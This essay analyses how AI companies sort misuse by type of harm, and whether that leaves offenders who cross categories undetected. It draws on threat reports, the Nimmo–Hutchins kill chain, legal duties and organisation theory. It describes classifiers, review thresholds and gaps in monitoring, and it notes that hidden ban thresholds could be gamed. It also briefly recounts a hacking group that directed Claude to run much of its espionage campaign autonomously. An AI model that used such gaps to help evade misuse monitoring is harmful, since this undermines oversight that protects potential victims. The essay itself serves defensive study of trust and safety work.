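# Whether sorting AI misuse by type of harm misses offenders who cross the types

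## How AI companies sort misuse, and what a blind spot is

AI companies forbid certain uses of their models and list them by type of harm, such as hacking, fraud, child sexual abuse and terrorism. This list is a misuse taxonomy, and each entry is a harm category. The list gives users rules to follow. Engineers also use it when they train detection software, and it may determine which employee reviews a case. Some offenders cause several of these harms at once, which raises the question of whether sorting misuse by harm leads companies to miss them.

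OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one such offender. In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked for help polishing a status report on the same campaign, one of a series about what the user called "cyber special operations". The user said operators had forged documents, impersonated US officials, hacked dissidents' livestreams, published private details of more than 20 dissidents and filed thousands of complaints against one critic's posts on X.

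OpenAI banned the account and filed the case under "Covert IO". IO stands for influence operation, a covert effort to manipulate public opinion, usually through fake accounts or outlets. The label is fair, but the conduct also falls under OpenAI's rules on harassment, privacy, impersonation and breaking into other people's systems. That makes the user a hybrid actor, meaning a person, group or network whose activity falls under two or more harm categories. OpenAI caught this user partly by luck, since the forgery and the hacking happened outside ChatGPT and the company learned of them only because the user pasted the paperwork into ChatGPT.

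### From a request to a ban

In a much smaller case, a user asks a chatbot to write a text message that pretends to be from a bank and tells the customer to reply with a security code. This is phishing, which Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for the Claude models lists under fraud, but someone still has to notice that the request breaks the rule.

Companies usually detect misuse with classifiers, which are models that score text or images for signs of one category of harm. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude and runs several at once during a conversation, each for a specific type of harm, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). To detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the company compares the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of uploaded images with a database of known CSAM. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes much the same methods, along with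 blocklists and reasoning models.

A score has no effect until it reaches a threshold, the score or number of violations at which the company blocks, reviews or bans. At a low threshold, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer away from harm, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer. Thresholds for whole accounts often depend on history. Google may restrict an account after repeated violations, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. OpenAI weighs past violations along with severity and legal requirements. Neither company gives a number for these account thresholds, and an offender who knew the number could stay just under it.

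Flagged cases then go to human reviewers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) is the fullest public description of this step, but it deals with violence, so reviewers may handle a phishing case differently. Trained reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case for closer investigation.

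A few cases reach a threat intelligence team, which traces the people behind accounts and publishes or shares what it finds. Anthropic's investigators look for unusual spikes in activity, check outside reports against the company's own records and follow hacker forums. An investigator might discover that forty other accounts have asked for nearly the same text as the bank message.

If the company finds a serious violation, it bans the account. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, about 63,000 a day. Human investigators cannot have studied more than a small fraction of those. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. The ban total includes accounts that broke the terms of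 service or the rules on supported countries, and Anthropic does not divide it by harm, so outsiders cannot tell how many belonged to fraudsters.

Reporting to the authorities is the last step, and most cases never reach it. Child abuse is the main exception. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in those six months to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown images produced another 2,018. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent danger to a child. Software matches a known image far more easily than it recognises what a person is trying to do, and these figures are consistent with that, though they do not show how much grooming the company missed.

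OpenAI reports potential violence to the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, a decision it makes separately from banning the account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) recounts that OpenAI detected and banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without referring the case to the police. Canadian police allege that the 18-year-old killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge the following February.

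### Several lists inside one company

Outsiders can see a company's written policy more easily than any other list it keeps. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that analyses such terms. The rules in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) date from 20 November, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has been in force since December 2024. Anthropic sorts its universal prohibitions under fifteen headings, OpenAI uses five and Google four. The table gives the headings in shortened form.

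| Conduct | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, malware | Computer or network systems; critical infrastructure; fraud | Protect people | Security of services |
| Phishing | Fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices | Empower people | Security of services |
| Other scams | Fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices | Empower people | Misinformation and misrepresentation |
| Influence operations | Disinformation; deceptive campaigns; democratic processes | Empower people | Misinformation and misrepresentation |
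| CSAM | Children's safety | Keep young people safe | Dangerous or illegal activities |
| Terrorism | Violence or hateful behaviour | Protect people | Dangerous or illegal activities |
| Harassment | Cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct | Protect people | Sexually explicit, violent, hateful or harmful activities |
| Tracking people without consent | Surveillance | Respect privacy | Dangerous or illegal activities |

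The companies classify the same conduct differently. Google puts phishing with malware and other scams with impersonation. Anthropic lists malware under both computer systems and fraud. It splits extortion across three headings. Extortion generally falls under fraud, but it falls under children's safety when the victim is a minor and the threat is sexual, and under cruel conduct when the offender threatens to share an adult's intimate images. The Com, a loose set of online networks engaged in hacking, extortion, child abuse and violence (764 is one of its best-known groups), would break rules under more than one heading in every company's policy. In principle this overlap does no harm, because a single serious breach is enough for a ban.

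AI companies also sort misuse outside their usage policies. Anthropic's staff consider five dimensions of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy) when they write rules and enforcement procedures. Threat reports also use categories that differ from those in the policies. OpenAI's February 2026 report has a chapter on "virtual targeting", a phrase that does not appear in its usage policies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) treats distillation, the training of another model on Claude's outputs, as one of seven harm areas, although it takes up only one line in the company's policy.

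In frontier safety frameworks, developers state which dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what safeguards follow. OpenAI has two, with different lists. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The governance framework addresses severe harms, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident. Ordinary fraud and child sexual abuse are on neither list. In its notes on its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) likewise discusses thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research.

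Unlike usage policies, which sort what people do with a model, these frameworks sort what the model can do. The two overlap in places. For example, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing before release, so it leaves this frontier risk to the people who ban accounts.

With so many lists, a company can classify the same case in several ways. The Chinese police account might count as harassment and impersonation in enforcement, as an influence operation in the threat report, and as harmful manipulation in the governance framework. The chapters of a threat report therefore don't reliably show how the company organizes its teams or classifiers.

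### Who does the work

Technology companies call this line of work trust and safety. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* describes three ways to divide a central team. A function-based structure has separate sub-teams for engineers, policy writers and operations staff. A service-based structure has a sub-team for each product. An abuse-type structure has separate sub-teams for harms such as spam, child safety and violent extremism, each responsible only for its own area, and a single policy team that writes guidance for all of them.

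Of these, only the abuse-type structure separates one person's fraud from their harassment. Sub-teams for separate services could each hold half the evidence on someone who uses both a chatbot and a programming interface, and when sub-teams are divided by function, a case changes hands at every stage.

For *Technology and Trust and Safety*, a study commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), Deloitte interviewed 26 trust and safety leaders across the digital economy. Companies most often organised sub-teams by the severity of the harm or by its type. However, 58 per cent of interviewees placed fraud and product integrity work in a different team, in another part of the business, or in a function parallel to trust and safety. DSIT warns that the sample is too small to represent the sector. According to TSPA's *Teams and Roles*, an investigator at a smaller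 company may handle child safety, fraud and spam, while large companies tend to hire specialists for each.

AI companies have published much less about themselves. Anthropic describes one Safeguards team with experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team seems to be divided by function, and its classifiers by harm. OpenAI refers to "integrity and safety teams" and to trained reviewers, and Google to automated systems and human review. In these accounts, none of the companies provides an organisation chart or a full list of classifiers, or explains who takes a case that spans two categories or whether a reviewer who opens a fraud flag also sees last month's harassment flag on the same account. The belief that AI companies assign investigations by type of harm is reasonable, but it rests mostly on the habits of the wider industry and could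 be wrong about any particular company.

### Message, conversation, account, actor

The unit of analysis is what a company judges at one time, which can be a message, a conversation, an account, or the actor behind several accounts. The choice of unit can matter more than the category. Our phishing text might pass as a bank's genuine notice if a classifier sees only that message. But the user may have asked earlier in the conversation how to hide a phone number, the account may contain a list of elderly customers, and the actor may run the same scheme from dozens of accounts.

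OpenAI says that, with violence, a single message can look harmless even when the pattern across conversations does not. Anthropic looks for such patterns with hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for problems across an account. The company says this helps it find behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations. In 2025 it described the technique as a way to monitor harmful cyber use and "computer use", Claude's ability to operate a computer. Analysing whole accounts therefore does not guarantee that a company checks for a wider range of harms.

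Pooling means judging an account or actor on evidence from several harm categories together. It needs a wide unit, such as a whole account, because one message rarely holds evidence of several different crimes. But a company can examine whole accounts without pooling if its fraud and child-safety systems check the same account separately and the company never combines their results.

Misuse is hardest to sort by actor, because a company must first work out which accounts belong to the same actor. Anthropic prohibits users from coordinating malicious activity across accounts or returning under a new account after a ban. Enforcing these rules depends on clues such as payment details, shared text or timing, which are often unrelated to any harm category.

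### A missing rule, a missing detector, a missing owner

A blind spot is harmful activity that a company has evidence of but does not act on, because no rule, detector or team covers the whole of it. If a scammer plans on one company's model and does the rest on another's, the rest is not a blind spot for the first company, which has no evidence of it. Based on what is public, Tumbler Ridge was not a blind spot either, because OpenAI saw the account and banned it. Making no referral was a matter of judgement, even if people think the decision was terrible.

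Sometimes no rule covers harmful conduct, so reviewers can't act on it even if they notice it. Companies guard against this with broad wording, such as Anthropic's ban on violating "any other applicable laws", so gaps are more likely for conduct that is new or lawful. Companies also add some rules late. The changes in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) include approval requirements for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models.

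A missing detector is a different failure, and probably a more common one. The rule exists, but no classifier detects the breach, either because nobody has built one or because the existing one examines too little at a time. In the Chinese case, a propaganda classifier that scored only the request to polish a status report, and not the report's contents, would have found little, because polishing a report is an ordinary office task.

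The missing owner is the kind of blind spot most closely tied to sorting by harm. Suppose an account used for an extortion scheme draws weak signals for fraud, harassment and hacking. Each signal goes to a different queue, where a reviewer correctly decides that the case falls short of the threshold for that harm. The company has evidence of the extortion, but it is split across the three queues. New rules would not help here, and better classifiers might not either. Somebody would have to be responsible for the account as a whole.

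People disagree about how often this happens inside AI companies. On the divided-evidence view, sorting by harm scatters the evidence about one actor, so nobody acts on it. On the specialisation view, separate categories catch more misuse than they miss, and some gaps are unavoidable. On the visibility view, most misses come from the limits on what one company can see, however it sorts that information.

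## The view that sorting by harm hides the offender

The divided-evidence view is older than AI chatbots and comes from people who investigated abuse on social media. Ben Nimmo, a specialist in influence operations, and Eric Hutchins, a security engineer, were both at Meta when the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published their paper *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* in March 2023. They wrote that online operations "do not always fit neatly into a single violation type".

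Their most familiar example is Russian military intelligence in 2016. Its officers hacked emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, ran fake personas on social media, placed articles under those personas' names on real news sites, and leaked the stolen files through a third party. Investigators already had frameworks for studying intrusions, influence operations, account takeovers and fraud, but each dealt mainly with one threat. An analyst who treats the Russian operation only as a hack will follow the malware and may never look at the personas or their articles.

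Nimmo and Hutchins warn that sorting by harm risks missing important parts of an operation, "underenforcing", and reinforcing the silos between teams. Differences in vocabulary make the silos worse. To a hacking specialist, "exploitation" means running unauthorised code on someone's machine, while some influence specialists use the word for spreading a message through bots and sympathisers. Two teams could read each other's notes without realising they were about the same offender.

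The examples show that operations cross categories, but they are weaker evidence that sorting by harm lets offenders escape. Meta disrupted one of the operations in the paper, an Azerbaijani campaign of hacking and disinformation, and recognised it as a hybrid. Nimmo and Hutchins describe a risk but do not count how often it occurs.

### Ten phases in place of one harm

Their remedy is a kill chain, a list of the steps an attacker goes through, any of which a defender can try to break. Hutchins co-wrote the 2011 Lockheed Martin paper that set out such a chain for network intrusions. He and Nimmo designed the new chain mainly for operations with human targets, from espionage to fraud and human trafficking. It has ten phases, some of which an attacker may skip. The table shows how they apply it to the 2016 hack and leak, which they call DCLeaks after one of the fake identities behind it.

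| Phase | What the operators do | DCLeaks, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring assets | Obtain accounts, servers, malware or premises | Leased servers, wrote malware, opened Facebook and Twitter accounts |
| Disguising assets | Make them look authentic | Invented the writer Alice Donovan, stole profile pictures, registered web addresses resembling Google's |
| Gathering information | Study possible targets | Researched victims on social media and examined their networks |
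| Coordinating and planning | Organise the work | Two military cyber units worked through the chain of command |
| Testing defences | Find out what gets through | Checked that the malware could connect to the target |
| Evading detection | Keep sidestepping defences | Shortened malicious links, sent stolen data through an intermediate server |
| Indiscriminate engagement | Post without seeking a particular audience | Posted on a WordPress blog |
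| Targeted engagement | Approach chosen people | Emailed malware to victims, offered articles and hacked files to news sites |
| Compromising assets | Take over accounts or information | Stole passwords, logged keystrokes, copied files |
| Enabling longevity | Survive exposure | Deleted logs, had "Donovan" protest her innocence to editors |

A hacking team would recognise the stolen passwords and an influence team would recognise Donovan, but the chain puts both in one record. It lists the malware emails and the article submissions together under targeted engagement, because each was an attempt to get a particular person to open something.

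Most kill chains begin with reconnaissance. Nimmo and Hutchins start earlier, because someone who wants to look through targets' social media profiles usually needs an account first, and probably a disguise for it. Any operation has to get online, so it needs an IP address and often an email address or phone number. They say this is equally true of espionage, election interference, sex trafficking and selling fake Ray-Bans. Operations differ most later, when the operators approach their targets.

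If that is right, a company can sometimes detect an operation before knowing what harm it will do. In a hypothetical example from Nimmo and Hutchins, an influence operation registers accounts through an obscure email provider and gives them computer-generated faces. Investigators find from their records that spies, harassers and spammers have used the same kind of face, but not the same provider. They should therefore work on detecting the faces, since that could expose several sorts of operation early. As real evidence, Nimmo and Hutchins report that all four networks Meta had taken down for coordinated fake activity by April 2022 used such faces. This suggests that the trick is common, but doesn't show that it is common across different harms.

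It is unclear how well the idea applies to AI companies. A social network sees the fake profile in use, while an AI company may see only the request to write the profile's biography. Many harmless people also write biographies for invented characters or connect through a VPN, so a detector that relied on these early steps alone would flag many innocent users.

### A scam operation that was more than a scam

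The best support an AI company has published for this view is OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). After a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned a network of accounts probably run from in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have linked to scam compounds. Some operators used dating profiles to win people's trust and then sold them fake investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered invented gambling bonuses or posed as police officers collecting fines.

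Users in the same network also made advertisements recruiting "chatters" with promises of flights, meals and visas. They kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI could not establish what had happened to any individual, but it regarded the material as a sign of human trafficking. It concluded that the boundaries between online fraud, organised crime and trafficking are "often blurred", and that companies need to target the organisations behind the scams as well as the scams.

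Sorting by harm could have failed here. A fraud classifier would probably not flag a table of salary deductions, and a trafficking classifier might label it ordinary payroll. The table becomes alarming once someone knows that the same network writes romance scams. But OpenAI did connect the two, so the case is also evidence that a company with separate harm categories can link activity across them. OpenAI does not say how long the accounts had been active or what flags they had already drawn, and those facts would matter most.

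### Five ways to lose track of one offender

An AI company that sorts misuse by type of harm could miss a hybrid actor in at least five ways. The examples below show how each might happen, and some are invented.

When misuse is sorted by type of harm, the evidence about one offender can be split among several categories and fall below the threshold in each. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a few banned accounts, probably from China, that had asked about individual Americans, the locations of federal buildings and face-swapping software, and had drafted emails that looked like attempts to manipulate the recipients. Classifiers for privacy, violence, impersonation and fraud might each have scored only one mild request, though OpenAI noticed the combination in this case. Facebook's internal report on the "Stop the Steal" movement, discussed in a later section, describes a similar difficulty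 on a much larger scale.

A company can also confirm every violation and still fail to add them up. Suppose it bans users after three breaches of the same rule. Someone with two confirmed scams, two cases of harassment and one of impersonation would keep the account despite five violations. Google and OpenAI both consider past violations, but their public descriptions don't make clear whether a scam and a threat count towards the same total. This would be the easiest of the five faults to fix, since it needs one shared counter and no new detection.

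Some conduct fits no proper category. The standard work on this problem is Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), which studies classification in settings such as medicine, nursing and apartheid South Africa. Bowker and Star argue that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they consider unavoidable but not harmless. People who sort things also need somewhere to put what doesn't fit. Bowker and Star found seven folders for this purpose on one of their own computers, including "misc." and "misc. correspondence".

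*Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) shows how a classification can fail people who don't fit its categories. Doctors at first associated AIDS with gay men, and one early name for it was "gay-related immune deficiency". Patients who had received blood transfusions and health workers who fell ill remained unclassified for several years. Star also points out that the official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand puts jobs with very few holders under "not elsewhere classified", a rule that would include the prime minister.

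Hybrid offenders are probably rare compared with ordinary spammers and scammers, so a company that builds categories around common cases may leave them out too. Swatting, a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home, is a small example. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Beyond Extremism* (2026) compared the rules of ten online platforms that matter to the Com and similar networks. As of November 2025, only Instagram's rules clearly covered swatting. Moderators on several others could have treated it as an illegal activity, but they would have had to make that connection themselves.

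A classification can miss important conduct even when nothing falls into "other". *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, to sort the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted the catalogue. Yet the most dangerous actor, an espionage group that had Claude carry out much of its campaign autonomously, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. The group stood out because its AI agent linked the steps together and made decisions along the way, which the catalogue had no entry for. For hybrid offenders, this is a more worrying precedent than an overfull "other" category, which at least gives someone a reason to investigate.

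Cases can also stall between teams. For example, a fraud reviewer might find a scammer threatening to publish a teenager's photographs and send the case to child safety, where a reviewer finds no illegal image in the account and sends it back as fraud. This can happen only where the teams are separate, and AI companies have not confirmed that theirs are, so it is the most speculative of the five.

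Finally, a company may punish one part of an operation while the rest continues. Anthropic investigated a French-speaking hacker, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys and also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic found both activities, but if a similar offender used a separate account for each, a cyber team could ban the account used to search apps and leave the shop running.

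The Institute for Strategic Dialogue blames "fragmented and reactive" enforcement for letting networks such as 764 regroup after bans. Some members keep dozens or even hundreds of fake email addresses and profiles ready. But a company that pooled its evidence across types of harm would also miss a new account unless it could link it to the old one. Sorting by harm explains why a company fails to remove an existing account, but it has much less to do with banned users returning on new ones.

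### A prediction that companies could check

If sorting by harm splits the evidence about an offender across categories, the records of people banned for one type of misuse who also commit others should contain earlier, weaker flags in those other categories. For example, an account that a company banned for hacking in August might have been flagged for mild harassment in March and for fraud in May.

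The test would have to show that hybrid actors have more such flags than harmless accounts of similar age and activity, because any busy account may collect a few false ones. It would also have to show that their flags come from more categories than those of offenders who stick to one harm. The company would have to identify hybrid actors from other evidence, such as court records, because using the flags themselves would make the test circular.

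The prediction would fail if all the earlier flags were in the same category as the eventual ban. That would suggest the threshold was too high, which could happen under any system of sorting. The prediction would also fail if there were no earlier flags, which would mean that either the classifiers were poor or the company had nothing to detect. Timing matters too, since a fraud flag an hour before the ban would have prevented very little.

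Only the companies hold these records. Anthropic could start with the 832 accounts in its cyber study, for which it already has activity summaries, and look for earlier fraud or harassment flags. The sample would be imperfect, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts they knew a lot about, but it would still be much better evidence than a handful of famous cases.

### A common language does not appoint anyone

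The kill chain lets two teams describe an offender in the same terms, but it does not make either team responsible for stopping him. Nimmo and Hutchins present it as a tool for analysis and a way to structure communication. Three reviewers could each record their part of an extortion scheme under the correct phase and still close the case.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's findings lend some support to this objection. It found that the platforms' rules already covered most of the harms these networks cause, despite gaps such as swatting. It sees enforcement as the main problem and wants internal policy teams to coordinate much more closely. This is an outside judgement, based on published rules and on watching the networks, but it fits the idea that the lack of anyone responsible for such cases is a bigger problem for companies than the lack of terms to describe them.

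A shared record does make ownership easier. Someone responsible for a whole account could search one set of notes instead of translating between four. If the notes showed that scammers and harassers relied on the same email provider, a company could ask one team to deal with that provider, whatever the harm. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that the kill chain is a complete remedy, but not to doubt that sorting by harm hides the offender. It also supports a modest alternative, keeping the harm categories and making one person responsible for cases that cross them.

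### What AI companies have taken up

By October 2025 Nimmo was principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). It is not public whether the team uses his ten phases internally, but some of its published methods are related. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach that "focuses on patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". In OpenAI's February 2026 report, the scam cases and the "virtual targeting" case all begin with the actor, followed by the behaviour.

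OpenAI also has its own three-step chain for scams, made up of the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring emotion) and the sting (taking money). In one February case, the ping was a set of social media advertisements that led Indonesian men to a flirtatious chatbot. In another, fake law firms offered to help scam victims recover their money. The chain fits both cases, and OpenAI used it again for the Cambodian network in July. But it applies only to scams, and because it starts with contact, it leaves out acquiring and disguising accounts, which are phases that Nimmo and Hutchins expect different harms to share.

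The labels have stayed much the same. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, still uses the heading "Covert IO". Anthropic also sorted its September 2026 report by harm, and used kill-chain terms in the cyber chapter. But that chapter also covers the stolen-card shop and a Russian-speaking actor whose bots opened verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, which Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory". Anthropic's investigators evidently followed these people into fraud, even though the chapter is about cyber misuse.

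Anthropic's cyber study comes closest to pooling. Guru and colleagues give each actor a risk score that covers activity in the Claude app, the coding tool and the programming interface. They add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so someone with clear malicious intent and working malware still scores highly without a known victim. This lets weak evidence count toward the score, but the accounts all came from one harm category.

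All of these are cases that specialist investigators chose to pursue. How often anyone looks across categories before an ordinary ban is not public.

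## The view that specialised categories are worth their gaps

Supporters of specialised categories can accept that sorting by harm sometimes splits the evidence about an offender. They argue that laws, experts, rules and detectors mostly deal with one harm at a time, and that any other arrangement would miss other cases. No major AI company seems to have published a full defence of its categories along these lines, so support for the argument has to come from law, a survey of online services and organisation theory.

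### Legal duties differ by harm

A company that finds a picture of child abuse, a terrorist video and a customer under sanctions has three sets of obligations that begin at different times.

Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company that gains actual knowledge of an apparent child abuse offence must report it to NCMEC "as soon as reasonably possible". Companies may also report offences that someone is only planning, but they do not have to, and they have no duty to search for offences. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, added child sex trafficking and enticement to the offences companies must report, and requires them to keep the contents of each report for a year. *REPORT Act*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, puts the fine for a first failure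 to report at $600,000 for small companies and $850,000 for large ones.

Companies must also store this material securely and limit which employees can see it. A fraud reviewer may therefore not be allowed to open the images on an account she is investigating. But the restriction covers only the material itself, so she could still learn that the account has a child-safety flag.

Under an EU regulation that has applied since June 2022, an authority in a member state can order a hosting company to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving the order. The regulation covers material that companies make available to the public, so it probably matters less for private conversations with a chatbot than for a social network. A company within its scope needs someone available at any hour who can recognise a valid order.

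Sanctions law depends on who the customer is. An American company generally may not provide services to a person on the US Treasury's sanctions list, even if the request is harmless, and the Treasury can fine the company even if it did not know the person was listed. If a sanctioned hacker asks a chatbot for a recipe, the company may have a legal problem that no harm classifier would detect.

These duties are a good reason to employ specialists but a weaker reason to divide investigations by type of harm. Sanctions law applies to a person regardless of what they type, and the other duties mostly concern what a company does after it finds something or receives an order. A reviewer responsible for a whole account could send the images to one specialist and the customer's name to another.

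The law also keeps changing one harm at a time. Senators Grassley and Durbin proposed the *STOP CSAM Act of 2026* as an amendment to the US defence bill. It would let victims sue online services that recklessly host CSAM or aid child exploitation. Recklessness usually means disregarding a known, substantial risk, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026). The House version of the bill omits this provision, and as of 5 December 2026 Congress had not published the negotiated text. If the amendment passes, a child-safety warning that two teams handed back and forth might become evidence in court. Companies would then have more reason to employ child-safety specialists, but also to make someone responsible for every warning.

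### What experts, users and classifiers need

A biologist who reads a question about growing a virus can often tell whether it is a student's exercise or a step where amateurs normally fail. A fraud investigator probably couldn't, but she would know why someone wants to open twelve bank accounts in other people's names. Both get better by seeing many cases of the same kind. Specialists also develop a shared vocabulary. Guru and colleagues could compare hundreds of hackers' accounts largely because the security industry had already agreed on names for hacking techniques.

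Users need to be able to read the rules and appeal decisions made under them. If a company bans someone for phishing, the user can explain that the fake bank message was for a staff training course, and a reviewer can check. If the company bans someone because its software flagged them as slightly worrying in five different ways, the user can say little in reply. Companies sometimes ban people wrongly, as Anthropic's overturned bans show.

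This is a good argument against banning people because of accumulated suspicions, but not against keeping a shared count of confirmed violations, which users could easily understand.

Classifiers need a category that people can define. Engineers usually train and test them on examples that people have labelled, and the labels are of little use unless two people reading the same message usually agree. People can mostly agree on what phishing is. "Hybrid offender" is much harder to label consistently, because the Chinese police account and the Cambodian scam network have almost nothing in common except that each crossed a boundary between categories. Newer language models can apply a written policy without special training, so adding a category takes less work, but someone still has to define it in the policy.

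Organisations can also share a detector more easily when they define the class in much the same way. In November 2026 OpenAI launched a free image classifier for CSAM that vetted organisations can use, according to Newsroom America. A shared detector for hybrid offenders would be much harder to build, since companies draw their boundaries in different places.

Finally, a company needs a separate measure for each harm, because an average can hide poor detection of the rare ones. Suppose it tests a general detector on 9,800 spam messages and 200 grooming messages. The old version catches 95 per cent of the spam and 80 per cent of the grooming, or 94.7 per cent of all the messages. The new version catches 98 per cent of the spam but only 40 per cent of the grooming, and its overall score rises to 96.8 per cent. If the company looked only at the overall score, it would think the detector had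 improved, although it now misses 120 grooming messages instead of 40.

Separate figures for each type of harm may also help teams get funding. In the interviews for DSIT, nearly all trust and safety teams found it hard to show a commercial return on their work. A child-safety team that can show how much more grooming it caught this year has some evidence to support its budget request.

If a company measures only its existing categories, it can miss a hybrid actor without any team's figures getting worse. The company could address this by collecting accounts known to have crossed categories and testing how many of them its systems catch. This would in effect make hybrid actors another category with its own score, which a defender of specialisation should readily accept.

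### Different methods catch different harms

The most direct evidence that detection differs by harm predates ChatGPT. For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (2022), Riana Pfefferkorn surveyed 13 people at 11 companies and organisations between April and June 2021. Their services included WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users. Pfefferkorn asked whether automated content scanning, user reports or metadata was most useful to their service against each of twelve kinds of abuse. Metadata is information about a message or account, such as its IP address or how often it posts. The table shows how many respondents chose each method for eight of the twelve kinds.

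| Kind of abuse | Scanning content | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Grooming and other child sexual exploitation | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Phishing or malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Terrorism or violent extremism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Harassment, threats or extortion | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Bots or inauthentic behaviour | 2 | 3 | 4 |
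| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Respondents clearly preferred scanning only for abuse imagery. They were split almost evenly on grooming, which companies often group with abuse imagery under "child safety", so that category may be too broad for choosing a detector. Anthropic's reports to NCMEC, which mostly come from image matching, show a similar contrast.

The survey is small, and Pfefferkorn warns against generalising from it. Most respondents were senior staff from her or her supervisor's networks, and they described their own companies. The survey also did not define "most useful". Scanning has improved a great deal since 2021, so the numbers are stronger evidence that methods differ by type of harm than they are evidence of which method is best today.

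User reports, the favourite method for nine of the twelve kinds of abuse, also work poorly for AI companies. The victim of a scam is not in the chat where the scammer wrote the message, so they can't report it there. AI companies therefore have to rely more on scanning, which makes well-defined classes more important to them than to a social network.

Other answers suggest that different detectors can use the same records. Nine of the services used metadata to detect abuse, and all nine looked at IP addresses, account names and the frequency of actions. Eight also looked at earlier abuse reports about the account. All nine used metadata against spam and bots, eight against phishing and abuse imagery, and five against terrorism and harassment. Pfefferkorn did not ask which records helped with which harm, but many records probably helped with more than one. A company could therefore keep a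 separate detector for each harm and still store what they find in one file per account.

### Why every division leaves a gap

The other main argument for specialisation comes from organisation theory. In "Notes on the Theory of Organization" (1937), the American administration expert Luther Gulick described four ways to divide work, by purpose, process, clientele or place. A fraud team is organised by purpose, a team of engineers by process, a team that deals only with state-backed hackers by clientele, and a team for one region by place.

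Gulick thought none of the four ways of dividing work was best, because a manager who divides it along one line must then coordinate it along the other three. Colwell's *The Big List Of Gulick And Urwick Quotes On The Science Of Administration* includes this passage from the 1937 volume: "If subdivision of work is inescapable, coordination becomes mandatory." It also includes a warning that friction is greatest where departments overlap.

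Thomas Hammond applied similar reasoning to intelligence agencies in "Why Is the Intelligence Community So Difficult to Redesign?" (2007). He argued that any structure bringing some kinds of information together keeps others apart, so reorganising tends to replace one set of problems with another. If he is right, a famous failure does not prove that an agency chose the wrong structure, since a different structure might have failed elsewhere.

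But this argument does not favour any particular structure. Herbert Simon's *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) makes the point with public health nurses. A city can give each nurse a district and have her do all the nursing there, or it can assign different nurses to school inspections, home visits and tuberculosis. Both are specialisation, one by place and the other by function, and the advice to specialise is "of no help at all" in choosing between them. Likewise, a team for fraud and a team for Cambodian crime groups are both specialised. A defence of sorting by harm would have to show that its gaps are smaller or easier to close than those of other structures, and there seems to be no published comparison for any AI company.

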